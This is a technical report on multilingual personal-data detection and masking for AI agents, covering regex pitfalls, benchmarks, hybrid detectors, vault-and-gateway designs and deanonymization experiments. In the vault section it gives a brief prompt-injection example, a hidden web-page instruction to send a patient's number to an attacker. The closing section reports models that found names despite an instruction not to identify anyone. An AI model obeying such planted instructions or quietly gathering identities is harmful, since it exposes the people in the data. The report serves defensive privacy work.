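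An additional test can make a detector miss real identity numbers. Swedish personal identity numbers begin with a birth date, so a developer might reject any number whose first six digits aren't a real date. But Sweden also gives coordination numbers to people who deal with its authorities without being registered as residents, and these add 60 to the day of birth. Someone born on 3 October 1970 could have the number 701063-2391. Its check digit is correct, but the date test rejects it because October has no 63rd day. A detector with this test would therefore miss the numbers of seasonal workers from abroad.

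Detection rules also go out of date. In October 2020, South Korea stopped calculating the last digit of new resident registration numbers as a check digit, and Presidio's recogniser tests that digit only in older numbers. A detector that tested it in every number would reject about nine in ten of the newer ones. Denmark stopped guaranteeing a valid check digit in new personal identification numbers in 2007.

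A detector's keywords fail in other languages even when its pattern works. Microsoft's *PII detection in different languages* explains that Presidio covers English by default, and that regexes work in any language but the keywords that support a match don't. For example, a Welsh hospital letter may label an NHS number "Rhif GIG", which an English keyword list doesn't contain.

Detectors often have no pattern for a country at all. In early 2026, Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* listed recognisers for identity numbers from Finland, Thailand and several other countries, but none for China, Sweden or Denmark. Filling the gaps is a lot of work because formats depend on the locale, meaning the combination of language and country. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (Meena, Skubisz and colleagues, 2025) covered about 336 types of personal data specific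 to 13 locales, or about 26 for each. It treated Dutch in Belgium separately from Dutch in the Netherlands because the two countries issue different documents.

### Names and addresses

Names have no fixed form that a regex can describe. A pattern for two capitalised words matches "Marta Ruiz", but also "Kind Regards". It misses 王芳 because Chinese has no capital letters. It also misses Suharto, the former Indonesian president, because he had a single name, as many Indonesians do.

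Address formats also vary between countries. A pattern that expects a house number and a street name fails on many Japanese addresses, which use block numbers instead of street names. In Costa Rica, an address may be a set of directions, such as "200 metres south of the church, blue gate". A regex could match "200 metres", but it would also match distances that aren't part of an address, such as those in swimming results.

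Microsoft's *Recognizers Development* says that simple patterns and word lists can't detect many types of personal data, and recommends machine learning or more elaborate rules for those. Purview, Microsoft's commercial tool for classifying a company's data, doesn't apply its classes for person names, city names and ethnic groups to free text, according to *supported classifications*. A company that relied on these classes could label the name column in its payroll database and still miss every name in its emails.

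### Why a passing check digit proves little

Detectors also flag things that aren't personal data. For example, 202-555-0103 is an American phone number from a range reserved for fiction, but it also passes the NHS number check. The NHS calculation gives a total of 129 for the first nine digits, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 11. Subtracting 8 from 11 gives 3, which matches the phone number's last digit.

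This happens to about one in eleven random ten-digit strings. Ten of the eleven possible remainders allow a valid last digit, and a random digit has a one in ten chance of matching it, so the overall chance is 10/11 × 1/10 = 1/11.

With an error rate of one in eleven, the number of false alarms depends on how many other ten-digit strings the detector reads. Suppose an agent's files hold a million ten-digit strings, of which 1,000 are real NHS numbers and the rest are order numbers, phone numbers and product codes. The detector finds all 1,000 real ones but also wrongly marks about an eleventh of the other 999,000, or roughly 91,000. Its recall, the share of real items it finds, is 100%. Its precision, the share of its marks that are right, is 1,000 out of about 92,000, or 1.1%. If the agent masks everything the detector marks, it will hide roughly 91,000 order numbers, phone numbers and product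 codes that it may need for its work.

Requiring a keyword nearby makes the detector much more precise. If a word such as "NHS" appears near 95% of the real numbers but only 1% of the others, the detector keeps 950 real numbers and about 910 false ones, and precision rises to about 51%. But it now misses 50 real numbers, probably including those in letters that use "Rhif GIG" instead.

Ordinary computer records can trigger many false alarms. Payment card numbers must pass the Luhn check, which doubles every second digit from the right, adds up the digits of all the results and requires a total divisible by ten. Computers often record the time as the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970, currently a 13-digit number. The timestamp 1764892800004, just after midnight UTC on 5 December 2025, has a total of 50, so it passes. The detector Presidio mistook some 13-digit timestamps for credit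 card numbers until its developers fixed this in July 2025. Nearly every line of an agent's logs has a timestamp, and about one in ten millisecond timestamps would pass the check.

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) measured precision by hand-checking 1,750 detections from the Pile, a huge collection of text for training language models. An earlier set of regexes had a precision of almost zero for American phone numbers. The researchers raised this to about 0.3 by adding rules that tested area codes and looked for signs of part numbers or book numbers nearby. One remaining false alarm was 2147483647, the largest value that a common type of computer integer can hold. It begins with 214, an area code for Dallas.

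Keywords also cause false alarms. Presidio sometimes increased a score because it found the keyword "lic", short for licence, inside the word "duplicate". Its developers added an option to match whole words only, but kept the old behaviour as the default so that Presidio could still find keywords inside compounds such as "creditcard". The choice matters more in German, where whole-word matching would miss the keyword "Personalausweis" (identity card) inside "Personalausweisnummer" (identity card number).

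### One number, three birthdays

A detector can recognize a real identity number but assign it to the wrong country. Packagist's *personal identity number*, the documentation of a software package that reads such numbers, warns that some Finnish codes have the same format as Danish ones, and that choosing the wrong country will usually produce a plausible but wrong birth date. Some strings also fit Sweden's format, such as 080623-9984, which passes all three countries' checks.

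| Country | How it reads the first six digits | Birth date | Why the check passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Day, month, year | 8 June 1923 | The first nine digits divided by 31 leave 4, the last digit |
| Denmark | Day, month, year | 8 June 2023 | Multiplying the ten digits by 4, 3, 2, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives a total of 176, which is 16 × 11 |
| Sweden | Year, month, day | 23 June 2008 | The Luhn total is 50 |

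In Finland, the hyphen means the person was born in the 1900s, while in Denmark the digit after it helps determine the century. The same string could belong to a 103-year-old, a three-year-old or an 18-year-old. An agent that infers age from the number could apply the rules for children's data to the 103-year-old Finn.

Some patterns are too loose to distinguish even two kinds of card from the same country. The default rules in Objective's *PII Properties*, a guide to a document-scanning tool, use the same 16-digit pattern for a Canadian motoring club card and a Canadian donor card. Many credit card numbers would also match it.

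Turning on every country's recogniser therefore produces more false positives. If ten countries each had a ten-digit number with its own independent modulus-11 check, a random ten-digit string would pass at least one of them about 61% of the time (1 − (10/11)^10). In *Filter recognizers based on locale/country*, Presidio maintainer omri374 (2024) gave more false positives and longer processing times as reasons to let users select recognisers by country. In July 2025 the project switched off 11 recognisers for Australia, India, Singapore and Spain by default, so a new installation doesn't cover Indian identity numbers unless someone turns that recogniser on.

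Q1ufeng (2026), a contributor to Presidio, has proposed letting a program choose the countries for each request. This would suit an agent better than one fixed list because its messages come from many places. But the agent would still have to guess which countries' numbers a message contains. Lucía's travel file might include a Spanish identity number, a Chinese supplier's phone number and a Danish colleague's passport, all in an English email.

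### What no pattern can describe

More patterns won't help with information that people express in ordinary words. A list of religious terms that includes "Catholic" will flag "the Catholic school on the corner", which may not reveal anyone's beliefs, but it will miss "Her first communion is on Sunday". Adding "communion" catches that sentence, but the next writer may mention a baptism or a fast. A list of diagnoses would likewise miss "I've stopped the insulin".

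Rare jobs are even harder to detect. No regex can determine that "She builds the church organs in our valley" describes only one person, because that depends on facts outside the text.

Even when a detector finds the right word, it must still determine whether the word describes a real person. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) has annotation rules that count "Religion: Hindu" in an employee's record as a disclosure, but not the word "religion" in a policy on hate speech. The rules also count "diagnosed with asthma" as a disclosure of someone's health, but not "medical information required".

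### The REDACT benchmark

REDACT tests how well detectors handle such differences across languages. It has 13,427 records in 25 languages and nine scripts, with labels for 51 types of personal data. A language model wrote the records, which imitate emails, chats, support tickets and logs, and all the people in them are fictional. Vats and colleagues varied the language, subject, length, format and other features so that nearly every pair of values occurs somewhere in the collection. They ran five detectors on a sample of 1,000 records, 40 in each language.

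The overall score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are. The main results count a detection as correct if it has the right type and at least partly overlaps the labelled text. The table also gives recall for the most sensitive tier, which covers religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, union membership, crime, health, allergies and dates of birth.

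| Detector | Kind | F1 | Recall, most sensitive tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Regexes and a small language-processing model | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | Model that finds types named by the user | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Model trained to find personal data | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | General language model | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General language model | 0.636 | 0.77 |

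Presidio therefore missed 93% of the most sensitive items, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 23%. Presidio did better on the least sensitive tier, which includes cities and job titles, but still found only 23% of those items. The other four had their best recall on the most sensitive tier. Presidio found just 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an account number, compared with 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

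The paper doesn't report which language or recognisers Presidio used. If it ran with the defaults, it was set up for English, although 960 of the 1,000 records were in other languages, and many of its national recognisers were off. That would be a fair test of what an operator gets by keeping the defaults, but not of what Presidio can do when configured for each country.

Local recognisers would probably have raised Presidio's overall score, but they could have done little for its 0.07 recall on the top tier, because REDACT puts identity, passport and account numbers in the middle tier. Birth dates are the main exception, since patterns for local calendars might have found more of them. Language-processing models for the other languages might also have helped, because Presidio has a type for nationality, religious and political groups. But Presidio came last in every language, including English,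 so the wrong language setting can't be the whole explanation. Jha (2026) found a similar weakness on PIIBench, a benchmark that combines English-language sources. Presidio had the best F1 of the eight systems tested, but it was only 0.1385, and Presidio found nothing for most types.

The language models' lead may be smaller on real text. Vats and colleagues caution that the generated records may state religion or health more plainly than people do. "Religion: Catholic" is easier to detect than a religion implied by Idris's lunch order and his request about Friday afternoons. Their paper doesn't yet compare results on synthetic and real data.

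The sensitivity labels are uncertain as well. Two annotators with written rules checked 510 items and agreed on the tier for 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 87% agreement. This makes small differences between tiers hard to interpret, but it is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 0.07 against 0.77, because both detectors were tested against the same labels.

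The tiers also follow European ideas of sensitivity. A version based on China's PIPL would put bank accounts in the top tier, so a regex could detect more of the data in that tier.

### What regexes do well

Speed is the main argument for regexes. Subramani and colleagues used regexes and simple rules because model-based tools, which they say include Presidio, were only slightly more accurate and far too slow for the Pile's 383 billion tokens (words or parts of words). An agent reads much less, but it may need to check every tool call before sending it. Microsoft's guide to writing recognisers suggests that more than 100 milliseconds per 100 tokens is probably too slow. At that limit, twenty recognisers running one after another would add two seconds to a 100-token call. A simple regex usually takes well under a millisecond, although a badly written one can get stuck on certain texts. In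 March 2026 Presidio's developers added a time limit, 60 seconds by default, to stop this.

Regexes are also cheap to run and predictable. They run on an ordinary computer, so the operator can check text for personal data without sending it to another company. The same text always produces the same result, and when a regex misses a number, a developer can find the cause, correct the pattern and add the number to a set of tests. An instruction in an email to ignore the next line has no effect on a regex, but a language model might follow it.

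Pattern-matching detectors are most accurate on types of data that have one format worldwide. PDF Tools' *Detection accuracy* reports F1 scores of 0.97 for credit cards, 0.99 for email addresses and web addresses, and 1.00 for MAC addresses, which identify network devices, but these come from the vendor's own tests on one dataset. Results are worse on messier text. On the Pile, Subramani and colleagues estimated that about 77% of the email addresses their detector marked were real personal data, compared with only 22% of the ordinary American phone numbers it marked.

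An operator has good reason to keep regexes for card numbers, email addresses and the national numbers it has tested, and to run them before any text leaves its systems. But it shouldn't treat a clean result as evidence that a message contains no personal data. Some newer detectors, such as the one in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), combine regexes with a language model that can take the surrounding words into account.

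## Building and testing a detector for many countries

Regexes miss most personal data that people describe in ordinary words, so an operator whose agent reads messages from many countries also needs a detector that uses context. These detectors all use language models, which vary in size. They differ mainly in how easily the operator can change the types of data they look for and whether the text has to leave the operator's computers.

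### Models that tag words

A tagger splits a message into tokens and labels each one. In a common scheme, the label marks a token as the beginning, middle or end of an item, as a single-token item, or as outside any item. In "Ask Marta Ruiz", "Marta" begins a name and "Ruiz" ends it. The software then picks the most probable sequence of labels, excluding invalid sequences, such as one where an item ends before it begins.

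Developers may not need many labelled texts to train a tagger. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) trained an open multilingual model that outperformed OpenAI's ready-made tagger after about 500 examples in English, and after about 100 in French, German or Spanish. The examples were synthetic, and the model only had to decide whether a token was personal data. When it also had to choose among 17 types, its F1 after 100 English examples fell from 0.634 to 0.360. Uppala recommends at least 2,000 examples for a tagger that identifies types of personal data.

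In *Meddies-PII*, Le, Ho and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model to write out the items it found, but this was slow and not accurate enough to compete. They then switched to a tagger, which they trained on synthetic clinical documents in 17 languages. On an outside Vietnamese benchmark, their tagger reached an F1 of 0.880, against 0.634 for OpenAI's tagger.

That tagger, the OpenAI Privacy Filter, is free to download and small enough to run on a laptop. OpenAI (2026) trained it to find eight types: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Changing these types requires retraining it. The filter depends heavily on clues in the text. In OpenAI's tests, it found 92% of phone numbers when the sentence introduced them, as in "my home landline number:", but 57% when the explanation came afterwards and 32%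 when there was no explanation. An agent that checks a tool call should therefore give the detector the field names as well as the values.

The evidence on other scripts conflicts. OpenAI reports an F1 of 0.895 for Russian and 0.878 for Arabic on its own synthetic messages, while Uppala measured 0.03 for Ukrainian names and 0.04 for Persian ones in general reference and news text. Many of those names probably belong to public figures, whom the Privacy Filter is meant to leave alone. But English scored 0.40 on the same benchmark, so public figures can't explain the whole difference.

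GLiNER2-PII is smaller still and takes the list of personal data types to find as an input, along with the text. An operator can add "Polish tax number", with a short description, without retraining the model. Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026) trained it to find 42 types, using 4,910 synthetic texts, mostly in seven western European languages. Polish was not among them, so the operator would have to test whether the new label works.

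SPY, a benchmark of legal and medical questions, counts only personal details about the person asking the question. GLiNER2-PII found about 70% of these details, but only 35% of its marks were right. The 35% figure understates its precision because correctly marking a doctor's name, for example, counts as an error.

### Language models given instructions

The operator can instead send the text to a general language model with an instruction such as "list every personal name exactly as it appears". Ordinary software then searches the text for each string the model returns, because models are unreliable at counting character positions. This method needs no training and works with any type of personal data the operator can describe. In Uppala's tests, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, found 95% of the items in SPY's medical questions, compared with 82% for the Privacy Filter. Zaratiana and colleagues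 measured 67% for the Privacy Filter on a smaller sample of the same benchmark, which is a reason to distrust small differences between published scores. GPT-4o did worse on text full of regular formats, where it often got the exact boundaries of items wrong.

### RECAP, a hybrid for 13 locales

Hybrid detectors use regexes for data with a regular format and a model for the rest. *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* (2026) uses Presidio to find phone numbers and email addresses, and a specially trained language model to find names, home addresses and identifiers that mix letters and digits.

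RECAP, which Rajgarhia and colleagues published in October 2025, covers more than 300 types of data in 13 locales, including Hindi in India and Dutch in Belgium. It uses GPT-4o without further training. Suppose it receives this message from São Paulo: "Ana Prado, Rua das Flores 31. CPF 52998224725." The CPF is Brazil's tax number for individuals.

First, RECAP runs the regexes for Brazil. Both the tax number and a mobile phone number can have eleven digits, so RECAP gives the long number two labels. A pattern for ages also marks "31". Meanwhile, GPT-4o searches the whole message for names, addresses, usernames and passwords. After this stage, RECAP's average F1 across the locales was 0.511.

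Next, for each item with several labels, RECAP sends GPT-4o the message again with the candidate labels and asks it to choose one. In this example, the word "CPF" shows which label is correct. This step raised F1 to 0.585.

The last step applies two filters. Ordinary code deletes a low-priority label that lies inside a longer one, so "31" is no longer labeled as an age because it is part of the address. For the remaining short numbers, such as ages and card security codes, GPT-4o reads the sentence and the ones before and after it, then confirms or rejects the label. F1 rose to 0.657.

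| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taggers | 0.395 | 0.362 | 0.360 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.795 | 0.437 | 0.558 |
| RECAP | 0.729 | 0.605 | 0.657 |

The patterns helped RECAP find many more items than GPT-4o alone, with slightly lower precision, but it still missed about 40% of the items. The comparison with taggers also gives RECAP an advantage, because the taggers detect only a few general types, such as people and places. The test scored an item's position, not its label. Rajgarhia and colleagues caution that their synthetic data may be simpler than real text.

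RECAP's recall in Vietnamese was 0.453, while a Vietnamese tagger scored 0.818. The tagger's test was easier, with 242 items to find instead of 2,250. Even so, an operator in Hanoi could hardly rely on a detector that misses more than half of the personal data.

GPT-4o is now an old model. Vats and colleagues more recently tested GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but these are also behind today's leading models, and Vats and colleagues used a benchmark too different for a direct comparison with RECAP. A current model would probably be better at finding names and choosing between labels. It is not yet known how much the patterns would still add.

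### Keeping the law out of the detector

Whichever method the operator chooses, it has to decide what the detector's labels mean. If the operator trains the detector to mark "sensitive data", it builds one legislature's definition into the model and will need new training examples and new tests when the law changes. It is better for the detector to identify the type of data, such as a Polish tax number, and for a separate table to record how each law treats that type. The table would list a Polish tax number as "ordinary" for the EU unless Polish rules on ID numbers cover it, "depends on harm" for China, and "ordinary" for California and India.

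When the main duties of India's new Act begin in May 2027, the operator changes India's entry for bank account numbers from "sensitive" to "ordinary" and leaves the detector unchanged. Each entry should have a start date so the operator can later show which rule the agent applied on a given day.

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) follows a similar principle, though without a legal table. Its detector marks every identifier of 12 types that is clear from the context, and the application selects the ones that matter. For example, the detector marks a company's switchboard number, which the Privacy Filter is trained to ignore. Later software verifies check digits, because their rules can change.

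The detector's labels have to separate every type of data that the laws treat differently. The Privacy Filter uses "account number" for passport, tax, card and bank account numbers. California treats a passport number as sensitive by itself but a bank account number only with its password, so a table that looks up rules by label could not apply California's rule. A wrong label can also lead to the wrong rule. In Hsu and Berlin's tests, one detector labelled a card number in a German message as a phone number. A company that blocks card numbers but only monitors phone numbers would have let it through.

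The table needs facts besides the labels, which may include whether a password is nearby, how old the person is, or what kind of organisation holds the record. Other parts of the system have to supply them. The table also needs rules for combinations of labels, since Idris's lunch order and his free Friday afternoon reveal more together than separately. If a law protects a kind of data that the detector has never looked for, as California's did with neural data, the operator has to add a label to the detector too.

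### Preparing the test

An average detection rate can hide a detector's failure in one country. In a test of card, social security and tax numbers, Hsu and Berlin's detector found every Dutch item but only 65% of the Hindi ones. If 90% of the items had been Dutch and the rest Hindi, the average would still have been 96.5%.

The operator should therefore report recall for each locale and each type of data, and then for the data that each law treats as sensitive. To get the last figures, the operator can group the same results by China's column in the legal table and then by the EU's, without running the detector again.

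The test also needs reliable labels. Meena and colleagues gave each text to at least two annotators and sent it to an expert reviewer if their agreement fell below 85%. The reviewer recorded whether an annotator had missed an item, chosen the wrong type or marked the wrong boundaries.

Annotators first need a written definition of each type of personal data, because the definition can matter more than the detector. When Hsu and Berlin scored the same output against two sets of labels, recall for social security numbers was 92% with their own labels and 24% with the dataset's original ones. The original labels often counted a bare code as personal data, such as the supposed passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", while Hsu and Berlin generally required some evidence in the text. Their rule is a problem in a test of many countries. It excluded a number in the Swiss social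 security format because no nearby word explained it, although someone who knew the format might have recognised it.

The test texts shouldn't come from the detector's developers. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) found that one open detector caught 87% of Russian identifiers in its developers' own dataset and 71% in someone else's.

### How many items to test

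Suppose the operator wants to know whether recall for Polish tax numbers is really 95% or only 90%. It decides that a detector with 90% recall should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing the test, and one with 95% recall should have about an 80% chance. The standard formula for the number of items is

n = ((1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) / 0.05)² ≈ 238

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two chosen probabilities. The square roots measure how much results vary by chance, and the 0.05 in the denominator is the difference to detect. The detector passes if it finds at least 226 of the 240 items.

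A test with 100 items is too small to reliably tell 95% recall from 90%. A detector would have to find at least 96 of them to rule out 90% recall, and one with a true recall of 95% would find fewer than that more than half the time. Comparing two detectors with these recall rates on separate texts takes about 430 items for each.

These figures assume that the items are independent. If every letter contains five phone numbers in the same format, a detector that misses one will probably miss the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same letter, 240 phone numbers provide as much information as 240 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 80 independent ones. The simplest remedy is to use more letters with fewer phone numbers in each.

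Testing all 336 locale-specific types that Meena and colleagues covered would take about 80,000 items. Few operators will do that, so they should give full samples to the types that would cause the most harm and combine the rest. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of recall, even if the detector finds every item in it. RECAP's test for Dutch in Belgium had 398 items, or roughly 15 per type if there were 26 types. Finding all 15 shows only that recall is probably above 78%, because a detector with 78% recall would find all 15 only about 2.5% of the time (0.78^15).

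A detector with high recall for single items can also leave personal data visible in most documents. Beskorovainyi's synthetic British documents contained about 26 personal items each. A detector that finds each item with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, would find all 26 in about 26% of documents (0.95^26). The best existing tool in his test found 95% of identifiers and 89% of names, addresses and organisations, but left at least one complete item visible in 58% of documents.

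Beskorovainyi's own hybrid reduced that to 0.2%, partly by masking every later mention of a name it had already found. An operator can easily copy that rule. The 0.2% is weak evidence of how well the hybrid would work on real letters, because he developed it on documents from the same generator as the test documents.

### The cost of masking too much

A detector could reach 100% recall by marking everything, so the test also has to count wrong marks. On English customer-support texts, Uppala found that more than half of the Privacy Filter's marks were wrong. In the sample email in OpenAI's announcement, the tool masks the date of a product launch and the number of a project file, neither of which appears to identify anyone. An agent given only the masked email could not add the launch to a calendar.

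Benchmarks full of personal data are a poor guide to the harm from false alarms because most everyday messages contain little personal data. Hsu and Berlin therefore adjusted each detector on 100,000 real chatbot conversations until it wrongly flagged each type of personal data in at most 0.1% of them. At that rate, an agent that reads a million messages a day would still produce up to 1,000 false alarms a day for each type. The operator should also run the agent's usual tasks on masked and unmasked text and count how many fail only when the text is masked.

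A stricter filter is worthwhile only if the false marks it removes matter more than the real items it drops. In Vietnamese, RECAP's last step removed 320 false marks but also dropped 39 real items, or about eight false marks for each real item lost. An operator should leave that step out if it considers a missed item more than eight times as bad as a false mark, as will often be the case for a tool call to an outside company.

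### Where the detector runs

RECAP's first step sends each complete message to GPT-4o. If another company hosts the model, the operator discloses any personal data in the message to that company before detecting it, and masking the text afterwards doesn't undo the disclosure.

A detector that runs locally avoids this problem. The Privacy Filter and GLiNER2-PII can both run on the operator's own machines. Hsu and Berlin's detector needs only a third of a gigabyte of graphics memory and took about 20 milliseconds per message, compared with 174 for the Privacy Filter on the same hardware.

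The operator may give up some accuracy in return. On the most sensitive data in REDACT, the Privacy Filter missed far more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Training a local tagger on a few hundred examples from each locale may recover some of the lost accuracy, and an operator with enough hardware can run a larger open model itself.

The operator can also mask what the local detector finds and send the rest to a stronger remote model for a second check. This protects later recipients, but the remote model's host still sees everything the local detector missed. The operator therefore has to measure the local detector's recall separately, because the combined score doesn't reflect those disclosures.

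Using a remote model to label real messages for a test raises the same problem, because the messages leave the operator's systems. The operator can use synthetic text for most of the test and have its own staff label a smaller sample of real messages on its own systems.

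## Choosing what to remove, replace or store

A detector only marks personal data. The operator still has to decide what to do with each item, and this depends mostly on whether a later step needs the real value. A clinic's agent needs a patient's number to phone him, but not to work out what kind of appointment he wants.

### Five ways to change a sentence

Suppose a hearing clinic's agent receives this message: "Owen Baird, 52, who makes bagpipes in Camden, Maine, needs his hearing aid refitted on 14 May. Call 207-555-0119." The detector marks the name, town, date and phone number. The clinic's software could change the text in any of five ways before the language model reads it.

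| Method | Result | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "52, who makes bagpipes in Maine, needs his hearing aid refitted. Call." | Choose the type of appointment |
| Masking | "NAME, 52, who makes bagpipes in TOWN, Maine, needs his hearing aid refitted on DATE. Call PHONE." | The same, and see what kinds of details the message contained |
| Reversible codes | "PERSON-1, 52, who makes bagpipes in TOWN-1, Maine, needs his hearing aid refitted on DATE-1. Call PHONE-1." | Tell people apart and, with other software, use the real values later |
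| Invented values | "Carl Denby, 52, who makes bagpipes in Houlton, Maine, needs his hearing aid refitted on 21 May. Call 207-555-0164." | Work with natural text, but not act on it |
| Less exact values | "A man in his fifties who makes musical instruments in New England needs his hearing aid refitted in May." | Count requests and plan roughly |

Masking causes trouble when a message mentions several people. If Owen and his wife both become NAME, the message no longer shows which of them needs the refit. Giving each person a unique code solves this, but only if the software identifies "Owen", "Mr Baird" and "O. Baird" as the same person.

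Invented values suit test data better than live tasks. An agent may treat an invented phone number as real, ring it and discuss Owen's hearing with a stranger, so the software should at least draw from numbers reserved for fiction. If an invented date ended up back in Owen's file, he would miss his appointment. The false date would also breach the GDPR's duty to keep personal data accurate.

Making values less exact works by increasing the number of people who fit the description. Camden has about 5,000 residents and probably no more than one bagpipe maker, while New England has about 15 million people and many men in their fifties who make instruments. But keeping one detail exact, such as bagpipes, can undo the effect. "A man in his fifties who makes bagpipes in New England" may still describe only Owen.

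If the GDPR covered the message, every version that mentions bagpipes would probably still be personal data for anyone who received it, because a bagpipe maker in Maine is easy to look up. Only the less exact version would have a good chance of being anonymous for an outside recipient. The coded version would remain personal data for the clinic regardless, because the clinic holds the key, as the SRB did in its case.

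Under China's stricter PIPL, the coded version counts only as de-identified, not anonymous, while the key exists. On a literal reading, even the less exact version isn't anonymous while the clinic keeps the original, because the clinic could compare the two and restore the details it removed.

HIPAA's Safe Harbor list gives almost the opposite result. A patient's state can stay, and so can his age if it is under 90, so deletion and masking remove everything on the list unless bagpipe-making counts as a unique characteristic. The clinic can use codes if it doesn't derive them from Owen's details and keeps the key secret. It can probably use invented values too, if they have no connection to the real ones. The clinic must also have no actual knowledge that someone could still identify him. The less exact version protects Owen best, but it fails because it mentions May and Safe Harbor allows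 only the year. To share it, the clinic would have to delete the month or ask an expert to approve the text.

### Keeping the real values in a vault

An agent that has to act on real values can replace them with reversible codes and store both the codes and the values in a vault that the language model can't read.

When Owen's message arrives, the vault creates a random code for each marked item. It stores each code with the real value, the task it belongs to and the tools that may receive it. The model reads the coded message and writes a tool call for the clinic's phone system to ring PHONE-1 and offer PERSON-1 an appointment on DATE-1. A gateway, ordinary software between the model and its tools, then checks whether the phone system may receive these values for this task. If so, it replaces the codes with the real values and sends the tool call. When the phone system returns "Mr Baird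 confirmed", the gateway changes the name back to PERSON-1 before the model reads the reply.

The gateway's check matters as much as the codes. If the agent read a web page with a hidden instruction to send PHONE-1 to an attacker's site, a gateway that restored values for every tool call would fill in Owen's number and send it. The AEPD recommends checking both the values an agent passes to a tool, using rigid formats to catch errors, and what the tool sends back. It also suggests that a person approve irreversible actions, such as payments and outgoing messages, and, before critical steps, authorise the use of any login details the agent finds in its memory.

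A vault also lets the operator apply data minimisation to each step separately. In the AEPD's example of an agent that replies to emails automatically, the grammar-checking step doesn't need the recipient's name, while the sending step needs the name but doesn't need to analyse the content.

Codes should change from one task to the next. If Owen were always PERSON-1, the company hosting the model could collect a year of messages about PERSON-1 and learn a lot about him. The AEPD recommends one-time tokens for an agent's own users, partly to prevent such profiling. It adds that these tokens keep an agent from giving outside services valid consent or signing contracts with them in a user's name.

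The main drawback is that the model can't use the values behind the codes. It can't detect that DATE-1 is a Sunday or that PHONE-1 is missing a digit. The gateway can answer narrow questions, such as whether DATE-1 is a working day, but each answer reveals some of the information the code hides. Models also sometimes copy codes incorrectly. If a call contains PERSON-11 and no such code exists, the gateway should stop the call rather than guess the correct code.

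A vault can protect only what the detector finds, and even the best existing tool in Beskorovainyi's test missed something in most documents. A vault also doesn't solve the problem in the bagpipes example.

### Identifying people from text without names

Several experiments in 2026 tested how much such leftover details reveal. Some used a collection of 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about how they use AI at work, which Anthropic published in 2025. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took 24 interviews that mentioned specific research projects and identified six of the interviewees by matching the projects to publications. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, identified nine of 33 scientists in the same collection. Their agent also identified users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from pseudonymous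 profiles and posts, which they say would take a dedicated human investigator hours.

Li and a colleague later searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%, that held up in several rounds of checking. But nobody outside Anthropic has the right answers, so the pair couldn't count the people they had missed or be certain about the ones they had found. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) therefore built a test with known answers.

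Wen and Li started with 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people invite questions about their lives, and had linked to web pages about themselves. A language model extracted facts from those pages and wrote an imaginary interview with each person about using AI at work. Reviewers then removed all personal names and other direct identifiers. Wen and Li told models in 15 configurations to identify the interviewees. Eleven of these could make up to ten web searches per interview, with results from r/IAmA filtered out.

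The five best configurations each identified 47% to 48% of the people. The fastest of the five took an average of 41 seconds per interview, so it could work through all 822 in under ten hours. For the six strongest configurations, 89% to 97% of the names proposed with high confidence were right, compared with 18% to 45% of all proposed names. Someone who wanted a reliable list could therefore keep only the high-confidence names.

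Every model that Wen and Li tested with and without web search identified more people with it, but three models still identified 15% to 28% of the people using only their training data. Anyone can download these three models and run them without a provider's safeguards. Taking away an agent's search tool therefore lowers the risk of identification but doesn't remove it.

Wen and Li then tested six protections on 143 interviews, using 12 configurations. At least one configuration had already identified the person in each of these interviews, so the starting identification rate is higher than for the full set.

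| Protection | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original removal of names | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks remaining names of people, places and so on | 62.0% |
| A model also paraphrases the masked text | 45.9% |
| A trained model finds identifying phrases, which are then paraphrased | 48.4% |
| A trained model finds identifying phrases, which are then removed | 35.1% |
| Invented values replace true details | 34.2% |
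| The text stays the same, but the model has instructions not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Presidio's masking changed only 0.42% of the characters, and at least one configuration still identified 85.3% of the people afterward. The reviewers had already removed the obvious identifiers, and the remaining clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a number of years.

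Replacing details with invented values prevented every configuration from identifying the interviewee in 44 of the 143 interviews. In others, some models detected that an invented detail contradicted the rest, treated it as a transcription error and still identified the right person. The trained phrase-finder did about as well by removing 2.64% of the characters. Wen and Li trained it on records of earlier attacks, including the models' search queries, so it learned which phrases had helped identify people.

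The instruction not to identify anyone had the lowest average identification rate, but its effect varied widely between models. Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more people with the instruction than without it. In 37% of the cases where models withheld a name, they had already found it during their searches. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview named nobody correctly under the instruction, yet the right name appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews. An operator who checked only that agent's answers would miss the names in its working text and perhaps its logs.

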